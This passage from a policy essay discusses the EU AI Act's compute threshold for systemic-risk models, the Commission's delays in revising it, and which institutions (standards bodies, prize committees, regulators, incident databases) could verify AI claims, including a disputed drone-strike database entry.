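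The Act partly corrects for both kinds of basis risk. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Under the Act, the Commission "shall" also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

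So far the Commission has not used the rule. In July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states on an update that September. In November the technology lobby group CCIA complained to Euronews (2025) that a package of amendments had left the "outdated" threshold unchanged. The Commission included a review of the threshold in its priorities for 2026 and gave work on the other criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had still not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within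 months. Article 51 still gave 10²⁵ in September 2026.

By then the number mattered more, because the Commission could enforce the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A duty to revise a number "when necessary" is evidently too weak. Fixing a date for each review, and letting the old number lapse unless someone renewed it, would have forced a decision.

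### Who could judge

Each of the likely judges would suit a different kind of claim.

| Candidate | Suited to | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies | Writing test methods and rules for borderline cases | Results from laboratories that developers don't own |
| Prize committees | Contests and proofs | The game record or proof, dated drafts, and the prompts and logs of any AI that helped |
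| Safety institutes and regulators | Scores for general or dangerous abilities | The model, the software around it, and the right to run unpublished tests |
| Incident databases | Keeping a register of claims and their status | Reports on wreckage, recovered software, medical records and operators' logs |

Standards bodies would be better at drafting rules than at deciding cases, because they are slow and the companies they write rules for often supply the experts on their committees. Prize committees decide well when the achievement is public, but settling disputes over credit requires private records. To find out whether Buckmaster's drafts influenced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for instance, a committee would have to see what data OpenAI had trained its model on.

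Of the possible judges, only regulators have the power to demand the evidence needed to check a threshold. Draft EU rules would let the Commission ask for a model's programming interface, source code, weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure it runs on, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The draft also sets criteria for the independence of outside experts. Erben and colleagues suggest checking a declared amount of computation by comparing two estimates, one based on the chips and how long they ran and the other on the size of the model. They also recommend investigating any model that performs suspiciously well for the amount declared, and protecting employees who report a false figure. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts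 Sunday with a 36-person team*, which is not many for tens of models. If a threshold covers more cases than its judge can examine, it only requires companies to file paperwork.

Incident databases are quick and open to everyone, but at present they mostly repeat the news. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine*, an AI-generated entry, counts the Zaporizhzhia strike among the "first confirmed cases" of its kind and states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". But the investigators concluded that an operator had chosen the station and that the drone missed it. The website warns readers not to treat its entries as the OECD's official view. A database could still be useful if it labelled each claim as reported, examined or established, and named whoever examined it.

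For weapons, investigators would have to examine the evidence on site. One model is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has sent teams to collect samples and interview witnesses after suspected attacks in Syria. A similar team could examine a drone's wreck and copy its memory before either army wiped it. But the organisation's inspectors work under a treaty that nearly every state has joined, and no such treaty exists for autonomous weapons.
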